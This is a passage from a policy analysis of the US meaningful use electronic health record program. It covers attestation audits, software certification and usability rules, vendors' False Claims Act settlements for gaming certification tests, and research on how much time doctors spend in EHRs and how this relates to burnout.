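Halamka and Tripathi see the dead letter boxes as part of a larger mistake. They argue that the government was using a program for buying technology to change how doctors practiced, while most payment rules still gave doctors no reason to change. So CMS prescribed in detail both what doctors should do with the software and how they should do it. Doctors had to enter the required data in a 12-minute visit while also adjusting to new billing codes and privacy rules. Doctors and vendors came to see meaningful use as a "check-the-box compliance program". Halamka and Tripathi still credit the program with speeding up adoption, giving patients access to their records and spreading standard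 medical vocabularies.

They also blame the lack of exchange on missing groundwork, such as a way to match patients across systems, and call information blocking a "myth". Congress had treated the practice as real a year earlier, when it prohibited it. The dead letter boxes fit their explanation better, because an organization with nowhere to send its records needed a fake recipient, while one that wanted to hoard them had no special need for one.

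### Who left

GAO found that 16 percent of the doctors Medicare paid for 2011 received no payment from either program for 2012. The figure for Medicaid was 61 percent, based on the 36 states with complete data. The Medicaid figure overstates how many dropped out, because those doctors could skip years, but one CMS official noted that a doctor paid for installing a system might still be far from meaningful use.

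CMS surveyed some participants who had dropped out. Some had not realized they needed to report again or had missed the deadline, some had changed vendors, and some found a full year of reporting much harder than the first 90 days.

*The impact of county-level factors on meaningful use of electronic health records*, which covers 2011 to 2018, found that 41.9 percent of primary care providers who had taken the first-year payment for adopting a system went on to demonstrate meaningful use. Medicare paid more than 250,000 doctors between May 2011 and June 2014, but only 194,200 reported successfully for 2015. At least a fifth had therefore stopped reporting to Medicare, though some had retired or moved to the Medicaid program.

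Quitting made financial sense for many doctors. The family doctor with $20,000 of Medicare charges would have had to meet the Stage 2 requirements, and perhaps upgrade her software, to collect a last payment of $2,000 and avoid a penalty of a few hundred dollars. Participation kept falling after Congress replaced the doctors' program, from 65.4 percent of Medicare clinicians in the successor program in 2017 to 35.7 percent in 2023, according to *Seven Years of Participation Churn in the Medicare Quality Payment Program*.

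### Attestation and the Inspector General's audit

To get paid, a doctor logged in to a CMS website, entered the figures from her EHR and attested that they were true. The website mainly checked her eligibility, such as whether she was alive, enrolled in Medicare and not hospital-based. If she reported recording smoking status for 92 percent of her patients, the website could not check whether she had. CMS could ask for evidence later, and doctors had to keep their documents for six years. Doctors also could not easily tell whether their software was counting correctly, and some vendors had cheated on certification.

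CMS hired a contractor to audit some participants after payment. In January 2013, on the advice of the department's Inspector General, it also began auditing some before payment. It used rules to flag attestations that looked risky and picked others at random.

For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017), auditors tested how well this worked by asking a simple random sample of 100 doctors for the documents behind their attestations. They drew the sample from the 250,470 doctors who had received $6.09 billion from May 2011 to June 2014, leaving out those whom the contractor had already audited or who were under investigation.

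Fourteen of the 100 sampled doctors had received payments they did not qualify for, worth $291,222 in total. That averages about $2,912 per sampled doctor, and multiplying by 250,470 doctors gives an estimated $729 million, or about 12 percent of the money. Because the sample was small, the 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from $402 million to $1.06 billion.

The 14 failures were less alarming than the total suggests. Twelve of the doctors could not produce required documents. Six had no security risk assessment, four had no evidence of the patient list, and three had no patient data to support their percentages (one doctor had two of these gaps). Of the other two, one reported on 90 days instead of a full year, and the other saw less than 20 percent of his patients at a site with a certified EHR, when the minimum was 50 percent. A doctor with no risk assessment on file might still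 have used the EHR with every patient, but would lose the whole payment. The $729 million therefore covers all payments that broke the rules, which is much more than was paid for software that nobody used.

The missing documents matter because a risk assessment is supposed to find weak points in the security of patients' records, and a doctor who had done one would normally have something in writing. CMS could have caught these cases by asking doctors to upload the assessment and the patient list when they attested. The auditors blamed CMS's "minimal" review of documents.

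CMS agreed to recover the $291,222. It only partly agreed to look for the rest of the $729 million and to check a random sample of later attestations, saying its targeted audits already dealt with the problem. The Inspector General's office replied that those audits were not catching this kind of error. In September 2017, CMS (2017) told Senator Charles Grassley it expected to recover the $291,222 by the end of the year. It made no promise about the rest, saying it focused on the areas of greatest financial risk and the best use of its resources.

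That would be a good reason if reviews were expensive. Based on the sample, random audits of doctors would have recovered about $2,900 each, so a document check that cost less would have paid for itself. CMS did not compare these amounts in its reply.

### Paying for tasks or for results

All of these measures were process measures, which count what a doctor or hospital does, rather than outcome measures, which record what happens as a result. In GAO's example of a job training program, enrollment is a process measure and the share of trainees who find work is an outcome measure.

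CMS had good reasons to start by measuring processes. A doctor can record smoking status today, the EHR can count the entries, and CMS can pay within months. A heart attack that she helps prevent might have been ten years away, and whether a patient has one also depends on income, habits and luck.

Individual doctors also have too few patients for reliable results. The law's third condition produced some early data on quality of care. GAO found that half of the doctors and 90 percent of the hospitals reported at least one quality measure for 2012 that covered fewer than seven patients in a 90-day period or fewer than 25 in a year. With six patients, one bad result changes the score by about 17 percentage points. The first round of certification also did not test whether an EHR calculated these scores correctly. If CMS had based payments on the scores in 2011, the amounts would have depended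 partly on chance and software errors.

Relying on process measures runs into Goodhart's law, as the dead letter boxes show. GAO found that the agencies had 26 performance measures for adoption and use but none for quality, efficiency or patient safety. Officials said they did not expect improvements in these areas until at least Stage 3. GAO answered that the agencies needed a baseline before then, and that early results could have guided the choice of Stage 3 measures. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. Three years later, GAO found that ONC still had no outcome measures for its work on patients' access to their records. This time the department accepted GAO's recommendation.

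The two sides are partly answering different questions. Small numbers make results a poor basis for paying one doctor, but they are much less of a problem across hundreds of thousands of doctors. CMS could have kept paying for tasks while studying a national sample to see which ones improved care, then dropped the rest. GAO made a similar recommendation, that the agencies track outcomes for the program as a whole and adjust it accordingly. Halamka and Tripathi went further and wanted CMS to replace most of the list with a few outcome-oriented quality measures and a focus on interoperability. Tying payment to those measures would still run into the small-numbers problem.

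CMS could also have counted a summary of care only when another doctor opened it, just as the 5 percent rule counted a record only when a patient looked at it. Hospitals could not then have met the requirement by sending summaries to an address nobody checked. But their payments would have depended on the software and habits of neighboring providers, and hospitals had already objected to depending on what their patients did.

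## Certifying the software

A doctor who met every meaningful use measure still received no subsidy if her software was not certified. She relied on the certificate because she had no practical way to check that a product would catch every drug interaction or send prescriptions in the right format. Vendors needed certification too, and Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises health care companies, wrote in 2017 that a vendor could not hope to compete without it.

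### From criterion to certificate

ONC issued its certification criteria in editions, and the 2014 edition accompanied Stage 2. According to ONC's *Certification Programs & Policy* (2012), ONC posted draft test procedures and test data in batches from September 2012 and gave the public two weeks to comment on each. A vendor then signed an attestation that its product met the criteria, an accredited private laboratory ran the published tests on it, and a certification body issued the certificate. One firm could both test and certify a product, as the Drummond Group has done for the vendor eClinicalWorks since 2017, according to *Permenter v. eClinicalWorks LLC*, a 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia in a whistleblower suit.

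One certification test covered electronic prescribing. Under the 2014 edition, an EHR had to send each prescription as a message in a standard format and identify the drug with a code from RxNorm, a government vocabulary with a separate code for each combination of drug, form and strength. A pharmacy's computer that receives the code for a 10-milligram lisinopril tablet does not have to interpret the name the doctor's software uses.

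Under ONC's *Test Procedure for §170.314(b)(3) Electronic prescribing* (2013), the tester chooses at least two of 16 sets of prescription data that ONC supplies, enters them into the vendor's product, and has the product generate the messages. She loads the messages into a checking tool from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which compares their format and some of their content with the expected values, and then reviews them herself. Each data set comes with a sheet showing a correct message, which ONC likens to the answer to a question.

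Testers had to use ONC's test data unless the product was too specialized for it or a change would make testing more efficient. ONC wrote that the data covered basic capabilities, not everything an installed system might have to do. It also rejected a suggestion to require the software to alert a doctor when a prescription fails to go through, because that was beyond the scope of the criterion.

ONC had good reasons to publish the tests. Several laboratories ran them, and shared data ensured that a product faced the same test at every laboratory. Vendors could also see exactly what a loosely worded criterion required. But publication also let a product pass without having the capability being tested. For example, an EHR containing the codes for only 16 drugs would pass every time if those were the 16 in the published script. If the tester instead picked two drugs at random from the 200 that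 doctors prescribe most, the same EHR would pass about six times in a thousand (16/200 × 15/199), even if all 16 of its drugs were among the 200.

Vendors could skip some tests. When neither a criterion nor the software had changed since the last edition, ONC accepted the vendor's statement that the product still passed. For the 2015 edition, ONC required only attestation for some criteria, and the certification body had to accept what the vendor declared.

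After the sale, the certification body handled complaints and carried out periodic reviews. Vendors had to file quarterly reports of changes that affected certification, keep records of complaints, and submit a plan to fix any failure the reviewers found. ONC could suspend or withdraw a certificate, but only for problems that fell under a certification criterion. It usually could not have acted on a doctor's complaint that ordering a blood test took too many clicks.

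### The usability rule

Usability is how quickly, accurately and comfortably the intended users can do their work with a product. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had recommended that the health department set requirements for how vendors manage quality and risk, with particular attention to usability. ONC responded in the 2014 edition with a criterion called "safety-enhanced design", which its *Test Procedure for §170.314(g)(3) Safety-enhanced design* (2013) spells out.

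A vendor had to apply user-centered design, in which designers study the people who will use a product, try versions out on them and revise. The criterion covered the eight functions where a mistake could most easily hurt a patient:

- ordering drugs and tests by computer
- warnings about drug interactions and allergies
- the medication list
- the allergy list
- clinical decision support, meaning the alerts, reminders and predictions that software shows to clinicians
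- the hospital record of drugs given at the bedside
- electronic prescribing
- merging lists from different sources into one

ONC accepted any design process the vendor chose. A vendor that followed an industry standard gave the standard's name, a description and a citation, and a vendor that used its own process named and outlined it. If the vendor had already designed a function using such a process, it could document that earlier work.

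The vendor also had to test the finished product on users, but could do so in a laboratory. Its test report had to describe the participants, tasks, measurements, results, main findings and areas for improvement. ONC made these reports public.

The tester checked that these documents existed and had all the required parts. ONC set no passing score and no minimum number of participants. Under these instructions, a vendor could apparently have asked four doctors to order a drug, reported that two picked the wrong dose, listed the dose menu as an area for improvement, and met the criterion.

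ONC had some reason to avoid judging the designs themselves. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* recounts how vendors insisted for years that usability was subjective and impossible to measure because it depends on the users' training, the setting and the other systems in the building. The argument suited the vendors, but it is partly true, since the same product can work well in one clinic and badly in another. A federal rule about screen layouts could also have made a poor layout hard to replace. ONC called its focus on the design process a first step.

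### What 41 vendors reported

Raj Ratwani and colleagues at MedStar Health, a hospital system in the Washington area, read the public reports of 41 vendors for a 2015 study in *JAMA*. About a third of the vendors had no user-centered design process or did not state one, according to Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards*. Naming a process was probably the easiest part of the criterion, and testers had instructions to check for it, yet these vendors' products received certificates.

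About 26 of the 41 vendors (63 percent) tested their products on fewer than the recommended minimum of 15 people, which the rules allowed. Seventeen percent tested products meant for physicians without using any physicians, and 12 percent described their participants too vaguely for the researchers to tell whether any were physicians.

Small tests miss problems. If a confusing menu trips up one user in ten, a test with five users has a 41 percent chance of catching it. The chance rises to 65 percent with ten users and 79 percent with 15.

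These reports may not match what vendors did. A vendor could have watched dozens of nurses at work while designing a product and then reported only a small final test, or it could have reported more work than it did. Readers could not tell which from the report.

ONC (2015) announced a stricter criterion for the 2015 edition, which would cover more functions and require more detail about the tests. Vendors now need at least ten participants for each function, according to *Safety-enhanced design* (2024). *Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability* (2019), by Ratwani and Kylie Gomes, compared vendors' results on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100, for products that met the 2014 and 2015 requirements. Scores fell for 44 percent of the 27 vendors, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Research*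 (2019). The vendors ran these tests themselves on small groups, so the changes for any one product may be noise. But the scores do not show that the stricter requirements made the software easier to use, and doctors in daily practice later rated their EHRs much lower than the vendors' test participants had.

### Why effort moved toward the test

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when someone pays for one task but cares about several. It begins with proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. A teacher can spend time drilling basic skills, which the test measures, or encouraging curiosity, which it does not. Payment by score makes drilling worth more to her, so she spends more time on it and less on encouraging curiosity. Her students may end up worse off even though their scores rise.

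Another example is a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but she cannot measure his care, courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without care is worthless and that the builder will put in a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee. They prove that her best contract is then a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality. Any bonus would make an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on care, so he would stop taking care.

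In most jobs the tasks compete less completely, and some bonus is worthwhile. If the worker does not mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

rate = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value of a little more work on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more work on the unmeasured task, and d is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If an extra hour is worth $50 on the measured task and $90 on the unmeasured one, and the worker drops half an hour of unmeasured work for each extra hour of measured work, the best rate is $50 − $45, or $5. It would be $50 if the tasks did not compete. If work on one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the rate should be above $50.

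Here the vendor is in the teacher's position. The certification criteria are the measured task and ease of use is mostly the unmeasured one. Consider an invented vendor with ten engineers who work 15,000 hours a year between them:

| Work | Ordinary year | Year of a new edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults and keeping the product running | 5,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Features that customers ask for | 5,000 hours | 1,500 hours |
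| Making screens quicker and clearer | 5,000 hours | 500 hours |
| Certification criteria | 0 hours | 8,000 hours |

If the vendor moved 1,000 engineering hours from the certification criteria back to the screens, it would miss the certificate, and its customers would lose their payments and leave. So it keeps an order screen that takes doctors 10 seconds longer per order than it should. If 1,000 doctors each place 40 orders a day, together they lose about 111 hours a day, and in nine working days they lose about as much time as the engineers saved by not working on the screens.

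In this example the vendor is honest, and every function it builds works. It might have wanted to hire more engineers, but other vendors were hiring for the same deadline. The deadline was also tight. ONC first approved the usability test procedure in December 2012 and was still revising the prescribing procedure in June 2013, four months before Stage 2 began for hospitals.

Unlike the teacher's bonus, certification gives a vendor nothing extra for passing by a wide margin. Once the product passes, the engineers can go back to improving the screens until the next edition of the criteria arrives. Customers also reward ease of use to some extent, though hospital managers seldom had to use the products they bought. Criteria and usability can also support each other. For example, a clean medication list built to satisfy a criterion can make prescribing quicker.

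Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives good reason to expect this crowding out, but it is hard to say how much happened because the evidence consists mostly of complaints and the timing of the rules. EHRs were awkward before the program began, and the informatics specialists who met in 2009 were already worried about their interfaces. *Multiple perspectives on clinical decision support* reports interviews at 15 clinical and vendor organizations, in which clinical staff constantly complained about the usability of every vendor's product, while vendors said they were paying much more attention to usability than before. Both could be true if the vendors had started from a low point.

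Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating.

### Sixteen drug codes

eClinicalWorks, a private company in Massachusetts founded in 1999, had more than 850,000 users by its own count. In May 2015 Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had helped practices install the product, sued it under the False Claims Act, the US law under which the government and whistleblowers recover money paid on false claims. The government took over the case and filed its own complaint in May 2017. The account that follows comes from the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*.

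In April 2013 eClinicalWorks attested that its product met the criteria of the 2014 edition, including the use of RxNorm codes in prescriptions, but it had not built that function. Its staff learned from the published test script which 16 drugs the tester would use and typed the codes for only those drugs into the software. A working product would have looked up any drug in the full database. The product passed and received its certificate on July 24, 2013. Employees later acknowledged in internal messages that it did not send RxNorm codes.

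The certification body tested the function again in May 2015, as a check on a product already in use. It used the same 16 codes, and the product passed again. That spring, however, it found that eClinicalWorks had failed another criterion, which required a practice to be able to export summaries for all its patients at once. An employee had written internally that he didn't think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data". Customers had complained about this fault, and checking for it did not rely on a list that the vendor had memorized.

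Meanwhile the product identified drugs with other codes, some of which were wrong. In 2014 and 2015, a business partner warned the company that the codes on some prescriptions did not match the drug descriptions. In December 2016, after learning of the investigation, the company told the government that it had not sent RxNorm codes before August of that year.

The department described other faults that reached doctors' offices:

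- Chart panels sometimes failed to refresh and showed the wrong patient's information, and sometimes information about several patients appeared at once.
- Under some conditions the software overwrote the dose or frequency of a medication.
- When a doctor adjusted the strength of a drug for a particular patient, the interaction check could fail to run.
- Some deleted imaging orders still appeared as current, and the log that was supposed to record users' actions was inaccurate.
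- One meaningful use report counted a single visit per patient when it should have counted them all. An employee wrote, "I'm not sure how to justify our numbers on this one."

Some faults that the company itself had labeled critical or urgent stayed on its list for months or years. The department alleged that the company relied too much on customers to find faults, and that a fault fixed in one version could return in the next.

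The department also alleged kickbacks. eClinicalWorks paid customers up to $500 for each new provider they referred, paid others to host visits or give references, and marked customers as "not referenceable" if they would not praise the product. By its own estimates, it spent at least $392,000 on referrals and site visits.

By November 2016, 39,480 providers using the product had attested to meaningful use. The department treated their claims as false because the software should not have been certified, but it said the providers did not know this. The False Claims Act also covers a company that causes someone else to make a false claim.

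Under the settlement, eClinicalWorks and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million, and a developer and two project managers paid another $80,000, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*. The total is about $3,900 for each provider who had attested, less than a tenth of the maximum each could have collected from Medicare. Delaney received about $30 million. For five years the company had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them free updates, move their data to a competitor without charge if they asked, and pay an outside organization to review its software quality.

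eClinicalWorks admitted no wrongdoing, RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks Not the First EHR Vendor Nabbed by the Feds* points out, and no court tested the claims. Some of the evidence came from the company itself, including its safety notices to customers and its statement about the missing drug codes. That makes the faults hard to dispute. The question that the settlement left open is whether the company meant to deceive the certifier, though a list of exactly the 16 codes in the test is difficult to explain in any other way.

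Three computer specialists who support medical practices have since sued eClinicalWorks over a later version of the software. They allege that the company obtained its 2015 edition certificate falsely as well, and one estimate puts the wrongly paid incentives at up to $388 million. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia partly refused the company's request to end the case before trial. In 2026 it sanctioned the company for the fourth time for withholding evidence. The sanctions do not settle whether eClinicalWorks cheated on certification.

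### Greenway, NextGen and Practice Fusion

Greenway Health settled with the Justice Department in 2019. The government alleged that Greenway's product did not use the standard clinical vocabularies, and that the company altered the copy it submitted for testing to make the certifier believe it did. The government also alleged that Greenway knew an earlier version miscounted the visit summaries doctors gave to patients, but left the error in place so that customers would still qualify for payment. In a statement that the website PogoWasRight reposted, a federal prosecutor warned that EHR companies "should consider themselves on notice".

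The NextGen settlement followed in 2023. The government alleged that NextGen passed its tests using an additional product it had designed only to run the test scripts, while the EHR it sold lacked some required functions. The Justice Department said the case was the fifth EHR company investigation that federal prosecutors in Vermont had resolved.

Practice Fusion gave its EHR to doctors for free and earned money from drug companies. In 2020 it admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for a clinical decision support alert about pain, and letting the company's marketing staff help write it. The alert prompted doctors to consider treatments that included long-acting opioids, in ways that departed from medical guidelines. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to paying for the alert.

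This alert would have been hard to catch by testing. Under the 2014 edition, software had to let a doctor look up who had developed an alert and who had funded it. A tester could confirm that the software had a screen for this information, but not that the information was true. A doctor who saw the alert had little reason to suspect it was an advertisement, and an active alert could help her meet meaningful use requirements.

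| Vendor | Year | Payment | Main claim about certification | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | 2017 | $155 million | Typed in the 16 drug codes in the test | None |
| Greenway | 2019 | $57.25 million | Altered the test copy to appear to use standard vocabularies | None |
| Practice Fusion | 2020 | $145 million | Failed the export criterion and lacked standard vocabularies | Admitted the opioid kickbacks, not the certification claims |
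| NextGen | 2023 | $31 million | Used an additional product built for the test scripts | None |

Practice Fusion was the only one of the four to face criminal charges, and prosecutors agreed to defer them if the company kept to certain terms.

### Fraud, building to the test, and crowding out

In all four cases the government alleged that a vendor had told its certifier something untrue. But a vendor could also build to the test without lying. Suppose its export function works in every office but takes nine clicks and runs only overnight. The vendor can truthfully show the certifier that the function works. The vendors who tested their products on six people did something similar with the usability criterion, for which ONC had set no minimum number of participants. The invented vendor with 15,000 hours did not even build to the test. It built every function properly but had little time left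 for the screens.

Each problem needs a different remedy. A tester who tried a few unpublished drugs, or looked at prescriptions from a real practice, would have caught the typed-in codes. Those checks would not help with the nine-click export, which already meets its criterion, so ONC would need a criterion for how long the task takes. The honest vendor needs a shorter list of criteria or a later deadline, because more criteria or tougher tests would leave it even less time to work on its screens.

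Whether a vendor committed fraud or built to the test depends on how its software works after the sale. ONC required certified functions to work accurately, reliably and safely in doctors' offices as well as in the laboratory, so a vendor could not defend a broken function by pointing out that it had passed the test. The vendors in Ratwani's study who named no design process are harder to classify. They hid nothing, since anyone could read their reports, and the testers should have noticed the omission.

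### The vendors' side and the value of a minimum

Ropes & Gray thought the complaint against eClinicalWorks arguably read like "a list of hyper-technical critiques" of very complex software. It noted that software companies routinely release products with faults and fix them as users report them, and it called the referral payments modest, open and common in the industry. The Justice Department acknowledged that other vendors also sent inaccurate drug codes. These points are fair for the missing vocabularies and the gift cards, but weaker for a chart that shows the wrong patient, since a doctor may act on it before anyone reports the fault. Ordinary bugs also do not explain how the 16 codes got into the software.

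The firm also saw that, because of the settlement, the government would now expect vendors to find faults before releasing software, as drug and device makers do. The extra testing would also take engineering hours away from other work.

Critics of certification argued that ONC should have no criteria for functions that the payment measures did not use. The Health Care Blog (2017) used the eClinicalWorks case to argue the opposite. The export criterion is a good example of why such criteria are useful. No meaningful use measure counted exports, and competition alone would probably not have produced the function. Vendors have a strong incentive to make leaving difficult, and a small practice choosing between products would seldom think to ask about exports until it wanted to switch.

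The criteria also gave buyers some assurance about features they could not easily test, such as whether a drug-interaction warning appears before the doctor completes an order. The shared vocabularies help everyone who receives a record, but a vendor gets little credit from its own customers for building them in.

The criteria also gave whistleblowers grounds for legal claims. Delaney could point to functions that eClinicalWorks had sworn its software performed. He would have had no such claim if the software had merely been slow and confusing. When ONC set out in 2026 to cut the list of criteria, it had to weigh the engineering hours saved against the loss of such claims.

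## Judging the effect on clinicians

A doctor's meaningful use report showed how many of her orders she entered by computer, and her software's certificate showed that it could accept them. Neither recorded how long the work took. A government that wants to know whether a mandated tool serves its users can watch them work, measure their time from the software's logs, or ask them. To find out whether the mandate caused a bad result, it also needs a comparison, with the same people before the mandate or with similar people who were never under one.

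CMS and ONC did little to measure how EHRs affected clinicians. Outside researchers did most of the measuring, mostly after the majority of doctors already had the software. They have good evidence on how much time doctors spend in EHRs, but much thinner evidence on why they spend it.

### Watching doctors work

Christine Sinsky of the American Medical Association and her colleagues had observers follow 57 doctors in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and orthopedics for 430 hours. According to *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), the doctors spent 27.0 percent of the office day face to face with patients and 49.2 percent on the EHR and desk work. Even in the examination room, they spent 37 percent of the time on the EHR and desk work. Twenty-one of the doctors also kept diaries and reported another one to two hours of work each night, mostly in the EHR.

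People often cite this study as showing two hours of EHR work for every hour with patients, but the two hours also include desk work unrelated to the software. The doctors came from high-performing practices that volunteered, so other practices may differ. The study did not compare electronic records with paper ones, and doctors already had plenty of paperwork before 2011.

*Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)*, a British study from 2025, offers a rough comparison, based on observing resident doctors, who are still in training, for four hours each. About a third of them used paper notes. The doctors with EHRs spent 44.1 percent of their time on tasks that neither involved a patient nor required a doctor, compared with 37.3 percent for those on paper, a difference of about 16 minutes in four hours. Hospitals that still use paper may differ in other ways, but on these figures most of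 the administrative work existed whether or not doctors had an EHR.

Recent American observations are close to Sinsky's figure for the examination room. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, observers watched 23 Veterans Health Administration clinicians during 211 visits. They spent 35 percent of an in-person visit on the EHR, or about eight minutes out of 24, and 46 percent of a phone visit. The share for individual clinicians ranged from nearly 20 percent to more than 50. Emergency doctors spent more than a third of their shifts on the computer, according to *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (2026), and appeared from logs to spend another one to two hours on it after the shift.

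### Counting minutes from the logs

Observers can follow only a few dozen doctors, but an EHR records every click, so researchers can use its logs to study hundreds of thousands. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) covers every American office-based doctor on software from Epic, the leading EHR vendor. It uses the logs of 200,081 doctors at 396 organizations from November 2021 to April 2022.

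For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the average doctor spent 5.8 hours working in the EHR. Notes took 2.3 of those hours, reviewing charts took 1.1, and orders and the message inbox took 0.8 each. Primary care doctors averaged 7.3 hours and orthopedists 3.3.

The doctor spent 3.4 of the 5.8 hours during clinic hours, 1.2 before or after clinic, and 1.3 on days with no appointments. A doctor with four eight-hour clinic days a week would spend about ten hours a week in the EHR outside clinic. The logs don't record whether her employer set aside paid time for this, so we can't assume that all ten came out of her personal time.

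These totals also depend on how long the software waits before it treats a doctor as inactive. Epic's logs stop counting after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement, so they can miss time a doctor spends reading a long note. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who used a 60-second timeout, found that primary care doctors there spent about 31 minutes writing notes per visit. Logs from another vendor, Cerner, showed less than six minutes per visit for family doctors. The doctors and the software also differed, but those differences probably don't explain all of a fivefold gap. If an agency capped documentation minutes without specifying how to count them, a vendor could meet the cap by shortening the timeout.

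Estimates of after-hours work vary for a similar reason. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* compares studies that assumed fixed office hours and found that 12 to 30 percent of EHR time fell outside them. The paper used pediatricians' actual schedules instead and found 15 percent.

The burden has not obviously eased since Holmgren's study. In a 2026 study of about 8,600 clinicians, summarized in the doctors' digest NEJM Clinician, primary care clinicians spent roughly an hour in the EHR for each hour of clinical care. That was before any of them adopted AI scribes, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. Holmgren's figure for primary care works out to 55 minutes, but the studies cover different organizations, so the difference may not be a real increase.

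### What doctors thought of the software

Time alone is a poor guide to the quality of software, since a doctor may spend ten useful minutes reading a patient's history. In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout*, Melnick, Dyrbye and colleagues (2019) asked American doctors to rate their own EHR on the System Usability Scale, the questionnaire that many vendors used in their certification tests. Each of its ten statements earns 0 to 4 points, and the sum is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score out of 100. A doctor who ticked the middle box every time would give the EHR a 50.

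Doctors gave their EHRs an average usability score of 45.9 out of 100. That put EHRs in the bottom 9 percent of products in more than 1,300 earlier studies, where the average is 68. Google search scores 93, a microwave oven 87 and Microsoft Excel 57. About 84 percent of the doctors rated their EHR below 68.

The survey ran from October 2017 to March 2018, and 870 doctors rated their software. Only 17 percent of those invited to the main survey replied, which would bias the results if angry doctors were more likely to answer. The researchers followed up with a sample of those who had not replied, got answers from about half, and found a similar rate of burnout among them.

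Melnick and his colleagues also measured burnout with a standard questionnaire. They counted doctors as burned out if they scored high on emotional exhaustion or depersonalization (a detached attitude toward patients), and about 46 percent did. Each extra usability point was associated with 3 percent lower odds of burnout, after adjustment for age, sex, specialty, workload and type of practice. If better software caused that difference, raising an EHR's score by ten points would cut the odds by about a quarter and lower the burnout rate from 46 to about 38 percent.

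The survey can't show that better software would reduce burnout, because exhausted doctors may simply rate everything lower. Emergency doctors and neurologists, who have high rates of burnout, rated their EHRs better than radiologists and some surgeons did, which counts against that explanation. But it also shows that decent software does not protect doctors from burnout when their jobs are hard in other ways. Usability accounted for only 5.8 percent of the variation in burnout scores. A later survey analysis by Melnick et al. (2020) suggests that task load might connect the two, since awkward software went with a heavier task load, and a heavier task load went with burnout.

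A vendor also cannot tell from a single score what to fix. *Electronic Health Record Usability, Satisfaction, and Burnout for Family Physicians* (2024) examined features separately. Doctors who could easily find relevant information were 14 percentage points more likely to be very satisfied with their EHR, and those whose alerts were useful were 11 points more likely. Readable screens made no detectable difference.

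### The same software in other countries

Many critics blame the meaningful use program for clinicians' problems with electronic health records. A good way to test this claim is to look at doctors who use similar software in countries that never had the program.

Lance Downing of Stanford and two colleagues, who had helped launch EHRs in the United States and abroad, noticed that doctors in Australia and Singapore looked forward to the software while American doctors rolled their eyes. *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018) reports that they then compared notes written in Epic and found that American notes were four times as long on average. Downing and his colleagues argued in an editorial that the extra text was mostly there to satisfy billing and compliance rules, but the average alone cannot show which rule produced which text.

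Jay Holmgren and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in 2021. They used Epic logs from January to August 2019 for 348 American health systems and 23 in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Oceania. ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency doctors, gives these daily averages:

| Activity | US, minutes a day | Elsewhere, minutes a day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 40.7 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Orders | 19.5 | 8.75 | 10.75 |
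| Messages | 12.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Reviewing records | 17.6 | 14.8 | 2.8 |
| All EHR use | 90.2 | 59.1 | 31.1 |

Notes explain only about a third of the difference in time, although they get most of the attention. American notes may be four times as long, but clinicians spent only a third more time on them, probably because the software fills in so much of the text. Automated tools produced 77.5 percent of the text in American notes and 60.8 percent elsewhere.

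Orders account for slightly more of the difference than notes do. Holmgren pointed out that American doctors prescribe electronically more than doctors elsewhere, who often write prescriptions on paper, where logs don't record the time. The incentive program probably did have an effect here, since it paid doctors to prescribe electronically. But writing a prescription by hand takes time too, so part of the ten minutes is work that doctors used to do on paper.

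Holmgren also suggested that fear of lawsuits leads American doctors to write longer notes, but he stressed that the study was not designed to find causes. The study's foreign group is small, and about half of it is in Western Europe.

### What happened when the billing rules changed

An American doctor bills an office visit at one of several levels, and a higher level pays more. Until CMS changed the rules on January 1, 2021, the level depended partly on how thoroughly she documented the patient's history and physical examination. This gave her a reason to record things she did not need for the patient's care. The old rules had been in place for decades and had nothing to do with the HITECH Act.

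If the billing rules were keeping notes long, notes should have become shorter after the rules changed. Nate Apathy and colleagues checked the logs of more than 300,000 American clinicians on Epic. Apathy wrote for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that bills shifted to higher levels almost at once, but notes "stayed stubbornly long" and took clinicians as much time to write as before.

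Apathy's data ended in April 2021, perhaps too soon for habits to change. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) followed 18,392 doctors on Cerner through the end of 2021. Time on notes fell by 16 seconds a visit in internal medicine, 14 in family medicine, 13 in cardiology and 7 in orthopedics, but it had already been falling slightly before the change. A family doctor with 20 visits a day would save less than five minutes a day. CMS had forecast a saving of only 19 seconds a visit.

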